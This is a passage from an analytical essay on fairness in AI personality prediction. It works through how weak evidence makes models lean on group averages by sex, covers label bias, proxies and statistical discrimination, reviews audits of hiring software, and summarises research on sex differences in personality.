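The weaker the evidence about an applicant, the more sex affects the model's estimate. Sex barely matters when the model uses the questionnaire, but with the video signal, the average for the applicant's sex gets 84% of the weight. This can happen even if nobody enters the applicant's sex, since An and Levitan report that deployed systems identify it from the voice with up to 95% accuracy.

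Brennan is wary of these estimates, even though their errors are smaller on average than those of the raw scores. The formula keeps people in their original order if everyone shares one group average, but using separate averages for women and men almost certainly changes that order. With the video signal, a man's reading has to be 0.84 of the signal's standard deviation above a woman's for their estimates to be equal.

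Brennan also points out that a person has a different estimate for each group they belong to. A developer could use the average for women, for women under thirty or for women who grew up speaking Mandarin, and each would give the same applicant a different score. The formula does not determine which group to use. Someone committed to accuracy would use every characteristic that improves prediction, but each added characteristic leaves fewer people in each group from whom to estimate the average.

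The estimates are also biased for most individuals. Suppose a man and a woman both have a true extraversion of 4.50. If we could record them many times, his estimates from the video signal would average 3.42 and hers 3.66. Both are far too low because the formula pulls each estimate towards the average for the person's sex, and his is lower because the average for men is lower. If the errors follow bell curves, the woman would get the higher estimate in about 74% of such pairs. For a trait that varies by degree, this is equivalent to failing Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions.

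### How a weak model enlarges the gap

Calibrated predictions have the same average gap between the sexes as the trait, 0.28 points in this example. But weak evidence rarely justifies a very high or very low estimate, so the predictions vary less than the trait does. Since d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, it is larger for the predictions than for the trait.

If a model explains 16% of a trait's variance within each sex, the standard deviation of its predictions is √0.16 = 0.40 times that of the trait. Dividing the trait's sex difference of 0.40 by this standard deviation gives an output gap of 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.0. Researchers usually report the variance a model explains across everyone, which includes variance due to the sex difference. If the trait's variance within each sex is 1 and the two groups are equal in size, the total variance is 1 + 0.40²/4 = 1.04. A model that explains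 16% of this accounts for 0.166, of which 0.04 comes from the sex difference. The remaining 0.126 is variance within each sex, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.356, so the output gap is 0.40 / 0.356, or about 1.1.

In general, if R² is the share of the total variance explained, then

output gap = d / √(R² × (1 + d²/4) − d²/4)

This assumes that the model can tell a speaker's sex from the recording. For a trait gap of 0.40, it gives the following results.

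| Variance explained | Output gap (d) | Chance that a random woman outscores a random man |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 61% |
| 64% | 0.51 | 64% |
| 36% | 0.69 | 69% |
| 16% | 1.1 | 79% |
| 8% | 1.9 | 91% |

Sixteen per cent is not unusually poor for this kind of software. The output of Booth and colleagues' extraversion model had a correlation of 0.47 with its labels, which means the model explained roughly 22% of their variance.

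The scores in the 16% row are accurate on average. Women and men with a predicted score of 3.60 both have an average actual score of 3.60, and the predicted difference between the average woman and the average man matches the actual difference. Picking the applicant with the higher score is also the best available way to guess which of two applicants is more extraverted.

But ranking keeps only the order of the applicants and discards the size of the gaps between their scores. A randomly chosen woman is more extraverted than a randomly chosen man 61% of the time, but the model ranks her higher 79% of the time. Sex accounts for about 4% of the variance in the trait and 24% of the variance in the predictions. An employer who sees only a ranked list can't tell that the applicants' scores are close together, or that much of the ordering comes from sex rather than from anything they did in the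 interview. The errors also hurt very extraverted men more than equally extraverted women.

A calibration check won't reveal this problem. A program that gave every woman 3.50 and every man 3.22 would pass, although it uses no information about anyone except their sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of scoring to redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank's scores can be calibrated even when they lead it to reject creditworthy applicants.

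Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that poor data can do similar damage without any ill intent. When they trained their diabetes model on inaccurate ages and body measurements for Asian patients, its estimates for those patients clustered around the group's average. The share of Asian patients above the testing threshold rose from 81% to 97%, and the scores remained calibrated.

Defenders of accurate scores propose using better information, which is consistent with the rest of their view. They can fairly blame the size of the gap in the 16% row on weak evidence rather than on the principle. But that defence is also a reason not to rank applicants with such a weak model.

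### If the labels are wrong

The argument so far depends on the labels being right on average for each sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They distinguish it from errors in the features, which are easier to fix. If a microphone distorts women's voices but the labels are accurate, a model that takes sex into account can learn to correct for the distortion. But if the raters who produce the labels favour women, the model has no accurate labels from which to learn a correction.

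Their advice is to predict an outcome that people record with less bias. For example, arrests for violent crime seem to suffer less from racial bias than arrests for drug offences, because the racial distribution of the people arrested matches that of the offenders victims describe. Lenders have an even better measure, since a missed payment is almost exactly what they want to predict. There is no comparable event for personality. A developer can replace strangers' ratings with self-reports, but then has to ask whether women and men describe themselves equally accurately.

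Biased labels do more damage in a weak model. Suppose the true gap is 0.20 and the raters add another 0.20 by favouring women. A model trained on their ratings will reproduce the whole 0.40 and look perfectly calibrated against them. The raters' error adds the same number of points to a woman's score whether the model is strong or weak, but a weak model's scores are closer together. When the model explains only 16% of the variance, the error equals about 0.56 standard deviations of the output. That would move a woman in the middle of the women's distribution past about a fifth of the other women if she alone received it.

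In this example, removing the labels' gap would be as inaccurate as keeping it, because removing it would understate the true difference by 0.20 and keeping it would overstate the difference by the same amount. Someone who cares about accuracy could instead use the ratings only to compare people of the same sex, and take the difference between the women's and men's averages from a more trustworthy source, such as a large questionnaire study. That difference would have to hold for the applicants, and women and men who apply for a sales job may differ less in extraversion than women and men in general.

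## The case for ignoring sex, and the case for not inferring personality

Someone could accept that women are more extraverted than men on average and still object to Kelley's formula. When a man and a woman supply the same evidence, the formula scores the woman higher because of how other women score. This objection suggests a rule that a model may report what a person's own evidence shows but may not use their sex to fill in the rest. Under this rule, women's scores on a questionnaire may average higher than men's if their answers do, but two people who give the same answers must get the same score.

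A similar rule exists in American college admissions. In 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down two universities' race-conscious admissions programmes, but it still let applicants write about how race had affected their lives. *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, takes this to mean that assessors may consider a generalisation about race if an applicant offers it, but may not supply one themselves. An applicant can explain how facing discrimination made her determined, but the college can't assume this from her race.

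### Two applicants with the same answers

In the running example, Kelley's formula gave a woman and a man with the same reading of 4.00 different estimates: 3.90 and 3.84 from the questionnaire, and 3.58 and 3.34 from the video signal. A model that ignores sex pulls both readings towards the overall average, which is 3.36 if the groups are the same size. Both applicants get 3.88 from the questionnaire or 3.47 from the video signal.

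The average scores of women and men still differ because their average readings differ. Random error spreads the readings out without moving the averages, so the standardized gap in the readings is d × √w, where d is the true gap and w is the reliability. For a model that uses sex, the standardized gap in the output is d / √w. For a true gap of 0.40, the results are as follows.

| Evidence | Output gap if the model uses sex (d) | Output gap if it ignores sex (d) | Extra squared error from ignoring sex |
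|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (reliability 0.80) | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.8% |
| Video signal (reliability 0.16) | 1.0 | 0.16 | 3.3% |

Ignoring sex reduces accuracy only slightly here, and it shrinks the gap between women's and men's scores most when the evidence is weak. But the scores are no longer calibrated by group. Everyone with a video reading of 4.00 gets a score of 3.47, although the women among them average 3.58 and the men 3.34. Someone who cares only about accuracy will object that the model underrates the women, and a supporter of demographic parity will object that a gap remains. So ignoring sex has to be justified on grounds other than accuracy or demographic parity.

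### Statistical discrimination

Economists use the term statistical discrimination for judging people by a visible characteristic because it predicts something harder to see. *SFFA and the Wrong of Race-Based Statistical Discrimination* illustrates it with two employers who both hire a man over a woman. One dislikes working with women. The other doesn't, but wants someone who will take less leave and knows that women take more on average. The second employer is discriminating statistically, and so is a model that scores a man lower because men are less extraverted on average, even if nobody involved dislikes men.

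The second employer lacks information, and one remedy is to collect more. Car insurers have used age and sex to estimate how well someone drives, but some now measure speed and braking through an app. An employer can similarly add questions to a personality test. Doubling the length of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.80 raises its reliability to about 0.89, according to a standard formula. The difference between the woman's and the man's estimates under Kelley's formula would then fall from 0.056 points to 0.031.

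More information isn't always available, though, and people accept many kinds of statistical discrimination. Commercial airlines can't employ pilots over 65, for example, because age predicts worse eyesight and slower reflexes. Starr (2023) points out in *Statistical Discrimination* that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let group statistics excuse otherwise illegal discrimination, but this doesn't explain what makes sex different from age. According to the Harvard note, race is different because it can cause relevant traits only through the way society treats people. That explanation is harder to apply to sex, because researchers disagree about whether sex affects personality only through social treatment.

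### What it means to treat someone as an individual

The usual complaint about statistical discrimination is that it fails to treat people as individuals. The legal scholar Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, separates two meanings of this. One is deciding case by case with detailed information, which a city could do for dogs by testing each animal instead of banning a breed. The other is a form of respect that we owe only to people, because they can shape their own lives. Eidelson says that judging someone while ignoring their choices is like judging a work of art while ignoring everything the artist did to the materials.

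Eidelson concludes that we should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how a person has shaped their life, and leave room for them to choose differently in future. An employer who assumes a man is reserved, despite his ten years of running a theatre group, fails to do this, but an employer who considers both the theatre group and the man's sex may succeed. Eidelson writes that respect for individuality "never requires excluding true and relevant facts". He is writing about race, and arguing against judges who think treating people as individuals means ignoring it.

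Another definition, by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, fits the rule even less well. He holds that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information reasonably available to us, including statistics. By this definition, if sex improves the prediction, an employer who deliberately ignores it would fail to treat applicants as individuals. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, criticises the definition for a different reason. She imagines a man from a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and silently condemns them as degenerates. He has wronged them even though he may have used all the information available to him.

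Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, come closer to the rule. They think treating people as individuals means recognising them as agents whose own beliefs, desires and intentions explain what they do. Judging someone by a social category such as sex doesn't meet this standard unless the judge also relies on evidence about the person's own mind. This seems to allow sex as one piece of evidence among several.

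So none of these theories requires a model to ignore sex altogether. They do give us reason to object to the video model, which gives 84% of the weight to the average for the applicant's sex. Accuracy may justify that weight when the video is all the employer has. But if the employer could easily have used a questionnaire, it chose to know less about the applicant and rely more on the average for their sex.

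Eidelson also discusses acts that are disrespectful mainly because of what people take them to mean. An applicant who learns that he lost points for being a man will probably feel insulted, even if the calculation was correct. This is a reason to leave sex out of the model, though the reason depends on social attitudes that could change.

### Does any prediction avoid generalising?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who defended the use of group generalisations in a 2003 book, argued that all evidence is ultimately probabilistic. Agreeing with the questionnaire item "is outgoing, sociable" counts towards extraversion only because people who agree with it tend to behave in extraverted ways. Similarly, Liu and Liang (2020) note that if we hear one person call another "sweetie", we infer that they are a couple. That inference relies on the generalisation that usually only couples talk that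 way, even though it feels like evidence about those two people in particular. In *Profiling and Particularity*, Barocas (2019) asks how it can be wrong not to treat someone as an individual if doing so is impossible.

The best reply is that every prediction does generalise, but an applicant has control over her questionnaire answers that she doesn't have over her sex. She could have answered differently, and if the program misreads an answer, she can explain what she meant.

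It also matters who is hurt by the mistakes. A misread answer can hurt anyone, and a different employer may read the next one correctly. But if every employer uses separate averages for women and men, the same very extraverted men are underrated each time they apply for a job that rewards extraversion. This may be why the age limit for pilots seems less objectionable, since everyone who lives long enough reaches 65. I would accept a 3.3% increase in squared error to avoid repeatedly underrating the same people, although someone choosing patients for a medical test might reasonably decide otherwise.

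This reply works better for questionnaires than for video. People choose their answers, but they have much less control over the shape of their face or the natural pitch of their voice.

### Why deleting the sex field is not enough

Computer scientists use the term "fairness through unawareness" for leaving a characteristic such as sex out of a model's inputs. Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) criticises this approach but describes it as still the dominant one. One problem is that other inputs can stand in for the missing one. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* gives the example of a program that recommends promotions without considering sex but penalises employees who take more paternity leave.

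Vocal pitch can play the same role in a video interview. If the model can identify sex almost perfectly from the voice, the output gap in the video example returns to about 1.0.

Removing every proxy for sex requires a definition of a proxy, and Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, shows that critics don't agree on one. Some definitions depend on statistical association, others on cause and effect, and others on what the developer intended. If any association with sex is enough, many features of the voice are proxies and the model may have little left to use. Under a definition based on intention, a developer who never thought about sex has used no proxies.

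Surprisingly, it can help to include sex during training. Suppose a simple model predicts extraversion as

a + b × pitch + c × woman

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the developer leaves out the last term, b absorbs some of the difference between the sexes. With that term included, b reflects only how pitch and extraversion are related among people of the same sex. The developer can then score every applicant with "woman" set to 0.5, so that the sex term is the same for everyone. The averaging formula that Zhu and colleagues approximated has the same purpose.

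Fixing "woman" at 0.5 can still produce wrong scores, because women's and men's voices differ so much in pitch. Suppose that women's pitch averages 4 within-sex standard deviations higher than men's, and that each standard deviation predicts 0.05 more points of extraversion. If women and men are equally extraverted on average, training will set c to −0.20 to cancel the effect of the pitch difference. Fixing "woman" at 0.5 removes that correction, so women score 0.20 points higher than men on average. The developer could avoid this by comparing each voice only with others of the same sex, but then the program would need to know the applicant's sex.

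### Abstaining in high-stakes settings

Not inferring personality at all avoids these difficulties. People who favour this approach in settings such as hiring argue that a program shouldn't influence someone's livelihood until its developers have shown that it measures what they claim.

By that standard, the research that Fang and colleagues reviewed in 2022 was not ready. None of the 60 papers on predicting personality from text addressed fairness or discussed how accurate a prediction could realistically be. Forty-one used an existing personality test, but only four of those reported earlier evidence that the test was reliable or valid.

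Fang and colleagues advise researchers to avoid unnecessary personality prediction, especially when it is only a step towards predicting something else. If a company wants to know which brands people prefer, it may be able to predict this from their words without estimating their traits. Similarly, an employer looking for good salespeople could try to predict sales rather than extraversion. (That would not settle the question of sex differences, since sales records can also be biased.)

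However, the survey doesn't support a general ban. It encourages researchers to apply the technology in clinical, professional and educational settings, for example to recommend careers, and it treats demographic information as a potentially useful input. The survey covers only text, so its count excludes the work on fairness in video models.

Privacy International, a London campaign group, provides more recent evidence about hiring software in *Humanless Resources?* (2026), its investigation of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the method. The researchers used free trial accounts to create ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members then applied, one for each role, submitting the same CV under ten candidate profiles.

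Both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. The researchers had set Talenteria to reject candidates who scored below 6 out of 10 and interview those who scored between 6 and 9, and the scores varied enough to move the same CV between the two groups. Both platforms also favored CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job description, even though these left out the names of employers and universities.

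Privacy International's tests were small, and they measured how well a CV matched a job, not personality or differences between women and men. The same CV got different scores. Such random variation doesn't favour either sex, but it breaks the rule that the same evidence should get the same score, even for a single person. Fang and colleagues suggest checking a personality model's consistency by making a trivial change to a text, such as turning a singular noun into a plural, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

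In its reply, Talenteria (2026) notes that human reviewers also judge the same CV differently. The company argues that its software applies the employer's criteria to every candidate and reads each CV in full, which a busy recruiter might not do. It has also updated its models and scoring since the tests, and recruiters can now override a score. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists consistency among the potential benefits of AI in recruitment, but warns that some scores may have "limited scientific validity". Defenders can also draw on Schauer's more general argument that fixed formulas often predict better than case-by-case human judgement, for instance about who will reoffend.

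Talenteria is right to compare its software with human recruiters, but its reply gives no figures for how much either varies. Applying the same criteria also doesn't make the software consistent if the resulting scores differ. The company could probably reduce the variation by averaging several scores for each CV, although a perfectly repeatable score can still be biased. An employer can also have fixed rules without inferring personality, by asking every applicant the same questions about the job and marking the answers against written criteria.

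## What large self-report studies find

The extraversion gap of 0.40 in the running example is fictional. The best current data come from *Revisiting Gender Differences in Personality* by Rammstedt and colleagues (2025), which analysed questionnaires from 143,313 adults in 27 countries. Women and men rated themselves about equally extraverted on average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism by 0.40 standard deviations, on agreeableness by 0.35, and on conscientiousness and openness by smaller amounts.

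These figures are more trustworthy than most because the samples represent each country's adult population and the questionnaires went through one consistent translation process. Many large personality studies instead rely on people who choose to take an online test.

In some of the countries, the researchers also compared scores on 15 facets. Usually one facet of each trait had a much larger gap than the others. Women scored higher than men on every facet of neuroticism and agreeableness, with the largest gaps in anxiety and compassion. So the neuroticism gap has more to do with how much people say they worry than with how easily they say they lose their temper. A questionnaire with more items about worry would probably show a larger gap, and so would a model trained on it.

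Results from volunteer samples are less consistent. Eagly and Revelle (2022), in *Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men*, cite Erik Noftle and Phillip Shaver's internet survey of 8,318 undergraduates. Herlitz, Frostegård and colleagues (2026), in *The power of many small sex differences in cognition, personality, and interests*, tested 2,767 Swedes aged 35 to 45. In the table, a positive number means women scored higher.

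| Trait | Rammstedt and colleagues, 27 countries | Noftle and Shaver, undergraduates | Herlitz and colleagues, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Agreeableness | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Conscientiousness | Below 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | Not significant | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Openness | Below 0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |

The neuroticism gap barely varies across samples, but the extraversion gap ranges from about zero to 0.32. The Swedish volunteers came through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and after the first two weeks the researchers showed these only to men. The volunteers were also unusually well educated, since 89% of the women and 74% of the men had at least three years of higher education. The men and women who volunteer for a 40-minute test may differ in ways that men and women in general don't. The studies also differ in country and age,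 so we can't attribute the whole discrepancy to volunteering.

### The earlier record

Researchers have reported the broad pattern for at least thirty years. Alan Feingold pooled earlier studies in 1994, and Paul Costa, Antonio Terracciano and Robert McCrae compared facets across cultures in 2001. David Schmitt and colleagues used a Big Five questionnaire in 55 countries in 2008, and Petri Kajonius and John Johnson measured 30 facets in a very large sample in 2018.

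| Study | Main result |
|---|---|
| Feingold (1994) | Women scored higher on anxiety and tender-mindedness, men on assertiveness |
| Costa and colleagues (2001) | The average facet gap was 0.24 among American adults and 0.19 among adults elsewhere |
| Schmitt and colleagues (2008) | In most countries women scored higher on every trait except openness |
| Kajonius and Johnson (2018) | Facets of the same trait sometimes showed gaps in opposite directions |

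Mohamed and Schuller cited a different study when they accepted that women and men may differ in personality. *Gender differences in personality across the ten aspects of the Big Five* (Weisberg, DeYoung and Hirsh, 2011) combined data on 1,751 women and 892 men from several research projects. About 70% of the participants came from online and laboratory studies based largely in one Canadian city. Participants received money or course credit, and their average age was 27. The gaps between women and men ranged from 0.06 to 0.48 and were largest in neuroticism and agreeableness.

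Women also scored slightly higher on extraversion, the result Mohamed and Schuller repeat. Rammstedt's team found no such gap in a much more representative sample more than fifty times as large, so developers shouldn't rely on the extraversion result. The older study is still useful for its detail, because it measured the two aspects within each trait, using ten items per aspect.

### Opposite gaps within one trait

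Weisberg and colleagues found that women scored higher on both aspects of neuroticism and both aspects of agreeableness. Extraversion was different. Women scored higher on enthusiasm, which covers sociability and positive emotion, and men scored higher on assertiveness. Openness divided in a similar way, with women higher on the aspect that covers interest in art and feelings, and men higher on "intellect". (The researchers warn that the intellect items partly measure people's confidence in their own intelligence. Women and men hardly differ in general intelligence.)

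Other questionnaires show the same division. Eagly and Revelle cite five studies of interpersonal traits that Richard Lippa pooled in 2001. On average, women scored 0.29 higher on a scale of gregariousness and extraversion, while men scored 0.41 higher on a scale of assurance and dominance. *Gender Differences in Agency and Communion across 137 Nations* (Berkessel, Salwender and colleagues, 2024) reports milder differences among more than six million people, with women slightly more communal and slightly less agentic than men.

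An extraversion score that averages the two aspects can hide both gaps. Suppose women lead by e standard deviations on enthusiasm and men lead by a on assertiveness, and the aspects have a correlation of r within each sex. The gap in the average is then

extraversion gap = (e − a) / √(2 × (1 + r))

If e is 0.30, a is 0.20 and r is 0.50, the gap in extraversion is only 0.06. (In Weisberg's data, the correlations between paired aspects ranged from 0.39 to 0.62.) An auditor checking the extraversion scores would find almost perfect demographic parity.

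In this example, if a woman and a man have the same extraversion score, the man is on average 0.25 standard deviations more assertive and the woman is 0.25 more enthusiastic. An employer who uses the score to find assertive people will therefore tend to overrate women and underrate men, and one who uses it to find warm, sociable people will tend to do the reverse. A model that outputs assertiveness and enthusiasm separately avoids this error, but its output will show sex differences that the single score concealed.

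The wording of the label matters for the same reason. The workers who labelled First Impressions picked the more "friendly" person, which sounds much closer to enthusiasm than to assertiveness. If it is, we should expect women to get somewhat higher "extraversion" labels even from workers who judged everyone correctly, and the near-zero gap in questionnaires is the wrong benchmark for these labels. Even so, a gap of 0.43 is large compared with most self-reported differences.

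Weisberg and colleagues also compared women and men who had the same score on one aspect of a trait. Women and men with equal scores on withdrawal, the aspect of neuroticism that covers anxiety and low mood, no longer differed in volatility. Men scored higher on industriousness than equally orderly women, although the two sexes had similar industriousness scores overall. A model that predicts one aspect from the other could show either pattern even if its labels contained no errors.

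### Small differences that add up

Psychologists have argued for years about whether women and men differ a little or a lot overall, using much of the same data. In 2005 Janet Hyde reviewed 46 meta-analyses of psychological sex differences and proposed the "gender similarities hypothesis", that women and men are alike on most psychological variables. Of the 128 differences she collected, 30% were no larger than 0.10 standard deviations and another 48% were no larger than 0.35.

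Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012), in *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, object to judging the overall difference from a list of small ones. If one town is three miles north and three miles east of another, the distance between them is 4.2 miles, although the average of the two figures is three. The researchers measure the distance between women's and men's average personalities in a similar way, with a statistic called Mahalanobis D:

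D = √(dᵀ S⁻¹ d)

Here d is the list of gaps on the separate traits, and S is the table of correlations between those traits within each sex. For two traits with a correlation of r, the formula becomes

D = √((d₁² + d₂² − 2 × r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²))

With gaps of 0.40 in neuroticism and 0.35 in agreeableness, D would be 0.53 if the two traits were uncorrelated. But people who score high on neuroticism tend to score lower on agreeableness. If the correlation r is −0.30, D rises to 0.63, because women score higher on two traits that don't usually go together.

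*Sex Differences in Personality Across Cultures* (Stewart-Williams, 2025) reports that Rammstedt's preprint gives a D of 0.67 for all five traits together. Del Giudice's team found much larger distances with the 16PF, a questionnaire that measures 15 narrower traits. Their data came from 10,261 Americans whom the test's publishers recruited in 1993 to match the national population. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from D if scores form bell curves and the groups are the same size.

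| Data | Scores combined | D | Overlap | Correct guesses of a person's sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rammstedt and colleagues | 5 traits | 0.67 | 74% | 63% |
| Noftle and Shaver | 5 traits | 0.84 | 67% | 66% |
| Weisberg and colleagues | 10 aspects | 0.94 | 64% | 68% |
| 16PF, questionnaire scores | 15 traits | 1.49 | 46% | 77% |
| 16PF, estimated error-free traits | 15 traits | 2.71 | 18% | 91% |

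Del Giudice and colleagues give the last overlap as 10%, a figure that people often quote. They divide the area the two curves share by the total area the curves cover, while the table uses the share of each group's curve that lies under the other. Both measures are legitimate, but we can't compare their 10% with the 84% overlap given earlier for a single gap of 0.40.

The increase from 1.49 to 2.71 comes from estimating the gaps in latent traits, which a statistical model infers from what several sets of items have in common, leaving out measurement error and whatever is peculiar to each set. Sensitivity, which contrasts sentimental, aesthetic people with tough-minded, practical ones, contributes a lot. Women scored 1.34 higher on it in the questionnaire. The usual correction for unreliability would raise that to about 1.5, but the latent estimate is 2.29. Without Sensitivity, D for the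 latent traits falls to 1.71, which is still large. Tim Kaiser, Del Giudice and Tom Booth repeated the analysis in 2020 on an open online dataset and found a D of 2.06 for the United States.

Eagly and Revelle think both sides are right about different things. A single question depends on many influences besides sex, so women's and men's answers to it differ little. When researchers add up many questions that all differ by sex, the other influences partly cancel and the sex difference accumulates. If k questions have an average correlation of v with sex and of c with one another, their total correlates with sex at

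k × v / √(k + k × (k − 1) × c)

In one study, 471 German speakers rated themselves on 20 personality descriptions that researchers had chosen because women and men tend to answer them differently. The average gap on a single description was 0.38. With v = 0.18 and c = 0.14, the formula gives a correlation of 0.42 for the total, which matches the study's result. This correlation is equivalent to a gap of 0.93.

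Researchers choose items for Big Five questionnaires to measure traits such as extraversion or agreeableness, and the sex differences in those items can cancel out, as they do in extraversion. That is one reason the Big Five produce a smaller overall sex difference (D) than the 16PF, which less often mixes items typical of women and items typical of men in one scale. D also never falls when researchers add another trait, so having 15 scales rather than five tends to raise it.

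### Which figure applies to a model

For a model that predicts a single trait, the relevant figure is that trait's own d, preferably from the questionnaire that supplied the labels. A multivariate D of 2.71 is no reason to expect a large sex difference in a model's extraversion scores. The latent estimates are also a poor guide to the labels, because they correct for measurement error, while the labels are ordinary questionnaire scores that still contain it.

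D becomes relevant when an employer combines several traits into one score. It is the largest standardized gap that any weighted sum of the traits can have, but the actual gap depends on the weights. In the earlier example, women score higher by 0.40 on neuroticism and 0.35 on agreeableness, and the two traits have a correlation of −0.30. A score that adds the two traits has a gap of 0.63, practically the maximum. An employer is more likely to want people who are agreeable and calm, and would subtract neuroticism from agreeableness. Women's higher neuroticism then offsets their higher agreeableness, and men score higher by a trivial 0.03.

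D also indicates how well trait scores predict someone's sex. At a D of 0.67, the best possible guess from all five traits is right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Guesses based on a recording of the person's voice are right far more often.

The Swedish study shows how much further other measures can go. Herlitz and colleagues gave volunteers 13 tests and questionnaires and used logistic regression, which estimates the probability that each person is a woman. They added the measures in stages:

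| Measures used | Correct classifications |
|---|---|
| Verbal fluency, memory and recognition of faces and emotions | 61% |
| The above plus two spatial tests | 73% |
| The above plus the Big Five | 77% |
| The above plus interest in people and in things | 80% |

Guessing "woman" every time would have been right 54% of the time. The 80% accuracy is weak evidence about personality in particular, because the largest sex differences were in interest in things (1.11) and the two spatial tests (about 0.7), with men higher on all three. The order of the stages also affects how much each set of measures seems to add.

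The regression also shows how correlations between traits matter. Women scored slightly higher on openness, by 0.10, but among people with the same scores on the other personality and cognitive measures, those with higher openness were more likely to be men. A developer who knows only the average gap in a trait could therefore misjudge how a model will use that trait alongside others.

### Differences by age

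These averages pool people of different ages, but the gaps vary with age. *Age as a Moderator of Gender Differences in Five-Factor Model Personality Traits* analyses online questionnaires from 3,038,567 people aged 10 to 65 in 68 countries. The effect of age on the gaps varied substantially between countries. The gaps in neuroticism, extraversion and openness were wider among older adults in countries with more individualistic values, higher levels of education, and later marriage and childbearing among women.

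Weisberg and colleagues found that the agreeableness gap was larger among older people, while the neuroticism gap was larger among the young and seemed to reverse at the oldest ages. The neuroticism result is hard to reconcile with the larger study, since most of Weisberg's participants lived in individualistic countries. The two results could both be right if the gap narrows with age in most places but less so in individualistic ones. Alternatively, Weisberg's estimate for older people may be imprecise, given how young the sample was.

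Neither study followed the same people over time, so if 60-year-olds show a different gap from 20-year-olds, the reason may be that people change as they age or that the two generations grew up differently. Either way, a gap measured in a general adult sample could be wrong for a pool of recent graduates. But only the generational explanation gives the developer a reason to expect the gap among 40-year-olds to change as one generation replaces another.

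Some evidence suggests that sex differences in related attitudes are smaller in younger generations. *Sex differences in personality traits are shrinking among younger generations* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Rainer Kotschy and Uwe Sunde of patience, risk-taking, trust and prosociality. Despite the headline, none of these is a Big Five trait. The study used two international surveys, one of about 80,000 people and one of about 380,000. The gaps between women and men were roughly a fifth smaller among people born in the 1980s than among those born in the 1950s. This result depends on the assumption that women and men in the same country age in similar ways.

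### Differences by country

Since 2001, researchers have repeatedly found larger sex differences in personality in richer and more gender-equal countries, though many expected the reverse. In *Sex differences in personality are larger in gender equal countries*, Erik Mac Giolla and Petri Kajonius used a 120-item questionnaire to measure D in 22 countries with more than 1,000 respondents each. D correlated with a country's gender equality at 0.69. This is a strong correlation, but with only 22 countries, a conventional 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.38 to 0.86.

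Equality may not explain why sex differences are larger in some countries than in others. In a 2024 review of the field, Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues found that economic measures such as gross domestic product best predicted the size of the differences. Rammstedt's team found larger gaps in more individualistic countries. Rich countries also tend to be individualistic and relatively equal, so these explanations are hard to separate with a few dozen data points.

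Ville-Juhani Ilmarinen and Jan-Erik Lönnqvist criticise the usual method of correlating a country's gap with its equality score. A gap is one average minus another, so it can grow because women's average rises, because men's falls, or because both move in the same direction at different speeds. In symbols, if W and M are the averages for women and men and Q is equality, then

Cov(W − M, Q) = Cov(W, Q) − Cov(M, Q)

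Studies that report only the gap between women's and men's averages leave out which average changed. *Linking gender differences with gender equality*, a literature review, describes a study of 53 countries that found a larger agreeableness gap in more equal countries, mainly because men there described themselves as less agreeable. The neuroticism gap showed no relationship with equality, although both women and men reported less negative emotion in countries that scored higher on a United Nations index of gender development and empowerment. It would be misleading to describe either result as women and men growing apart as countries become more equal.

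Random measurement error could also produce part of the pattern, because it shrinks a standardized gap. If the true gap is 0.40 everywhere, the measured gap will be 0.36 where the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80 and 0.31 where it is 0.60. Questionnaires that psychologists wrote in English for American students may well be less reliable elsewhere. Careful translation, as in the 27-country study, reduces this problem but probably can't remove it.

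Researchers disagree about what causes the gaps. Evolutionary psychologists point to women's and men's different roles in reproduction, while social role theorists point to the different behaviour that societies expect and reward. A developer can estimate how large a gap is today without knowing its cause. Knowing the cause would mainly help in predicting whether the gap will last.

### Using one population's gap on another

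A published gap may not hold for the people a developer's model will score, even within one country. In Weisberg's sample, the agreeableness gap was larger among White participants than among Asian participants. The compassion gap was smaller in the laboratory than online because men described themselves as more compassionate in the laboratory. Job applicants have a stronger motive to present themselves well than study participants do, and they have also chosen the job, so their gap could easily differ from the one in a national survey.

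Under Kelley's formula, assuming the wrong gap distorts the estimates more when the evidence is weak. If the developer assumes a gap of 0.40 but the gap among the applicants is only 0.10, the estimates for a woman and a man who gave the same answers on the questionnaire from the running example will differ by 0.06 standard deviations more than they should. With the video signal, the excess is 0.25.

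A model can make this mistake even if nobody programs a gap into it. If it learned from American labels in which women scored higher than men on neuroticism, and it can recognise a female voice, it will tend to apply the American gap wherever a company uses it. Hofmann, Rozgonjuk and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict gender from Americans' questionnaire answers, then tested them on data from 74 countries. The developer of a personality model could run a similar check by collecting questionnaires from a sample of local applicants and comparing the gap in their answers with the gap in the model's predictions.

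A developer without local data can assume either a published gap or no gap. If the groups are the same size, the extra squared error depends on the distance between the assumed gap and the true one. Assuming 0.40 is more accurate than assuming zero only if the true gap among the applicants is above 0.20. For neuroticism, it is reasonable to assume the true gap is that large in many countries, because all three samples above show a gap of 0.40 or more. For extraversion, the representative data give no good reason to assume a gap.

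## Why self-reports differ from other people's judgements

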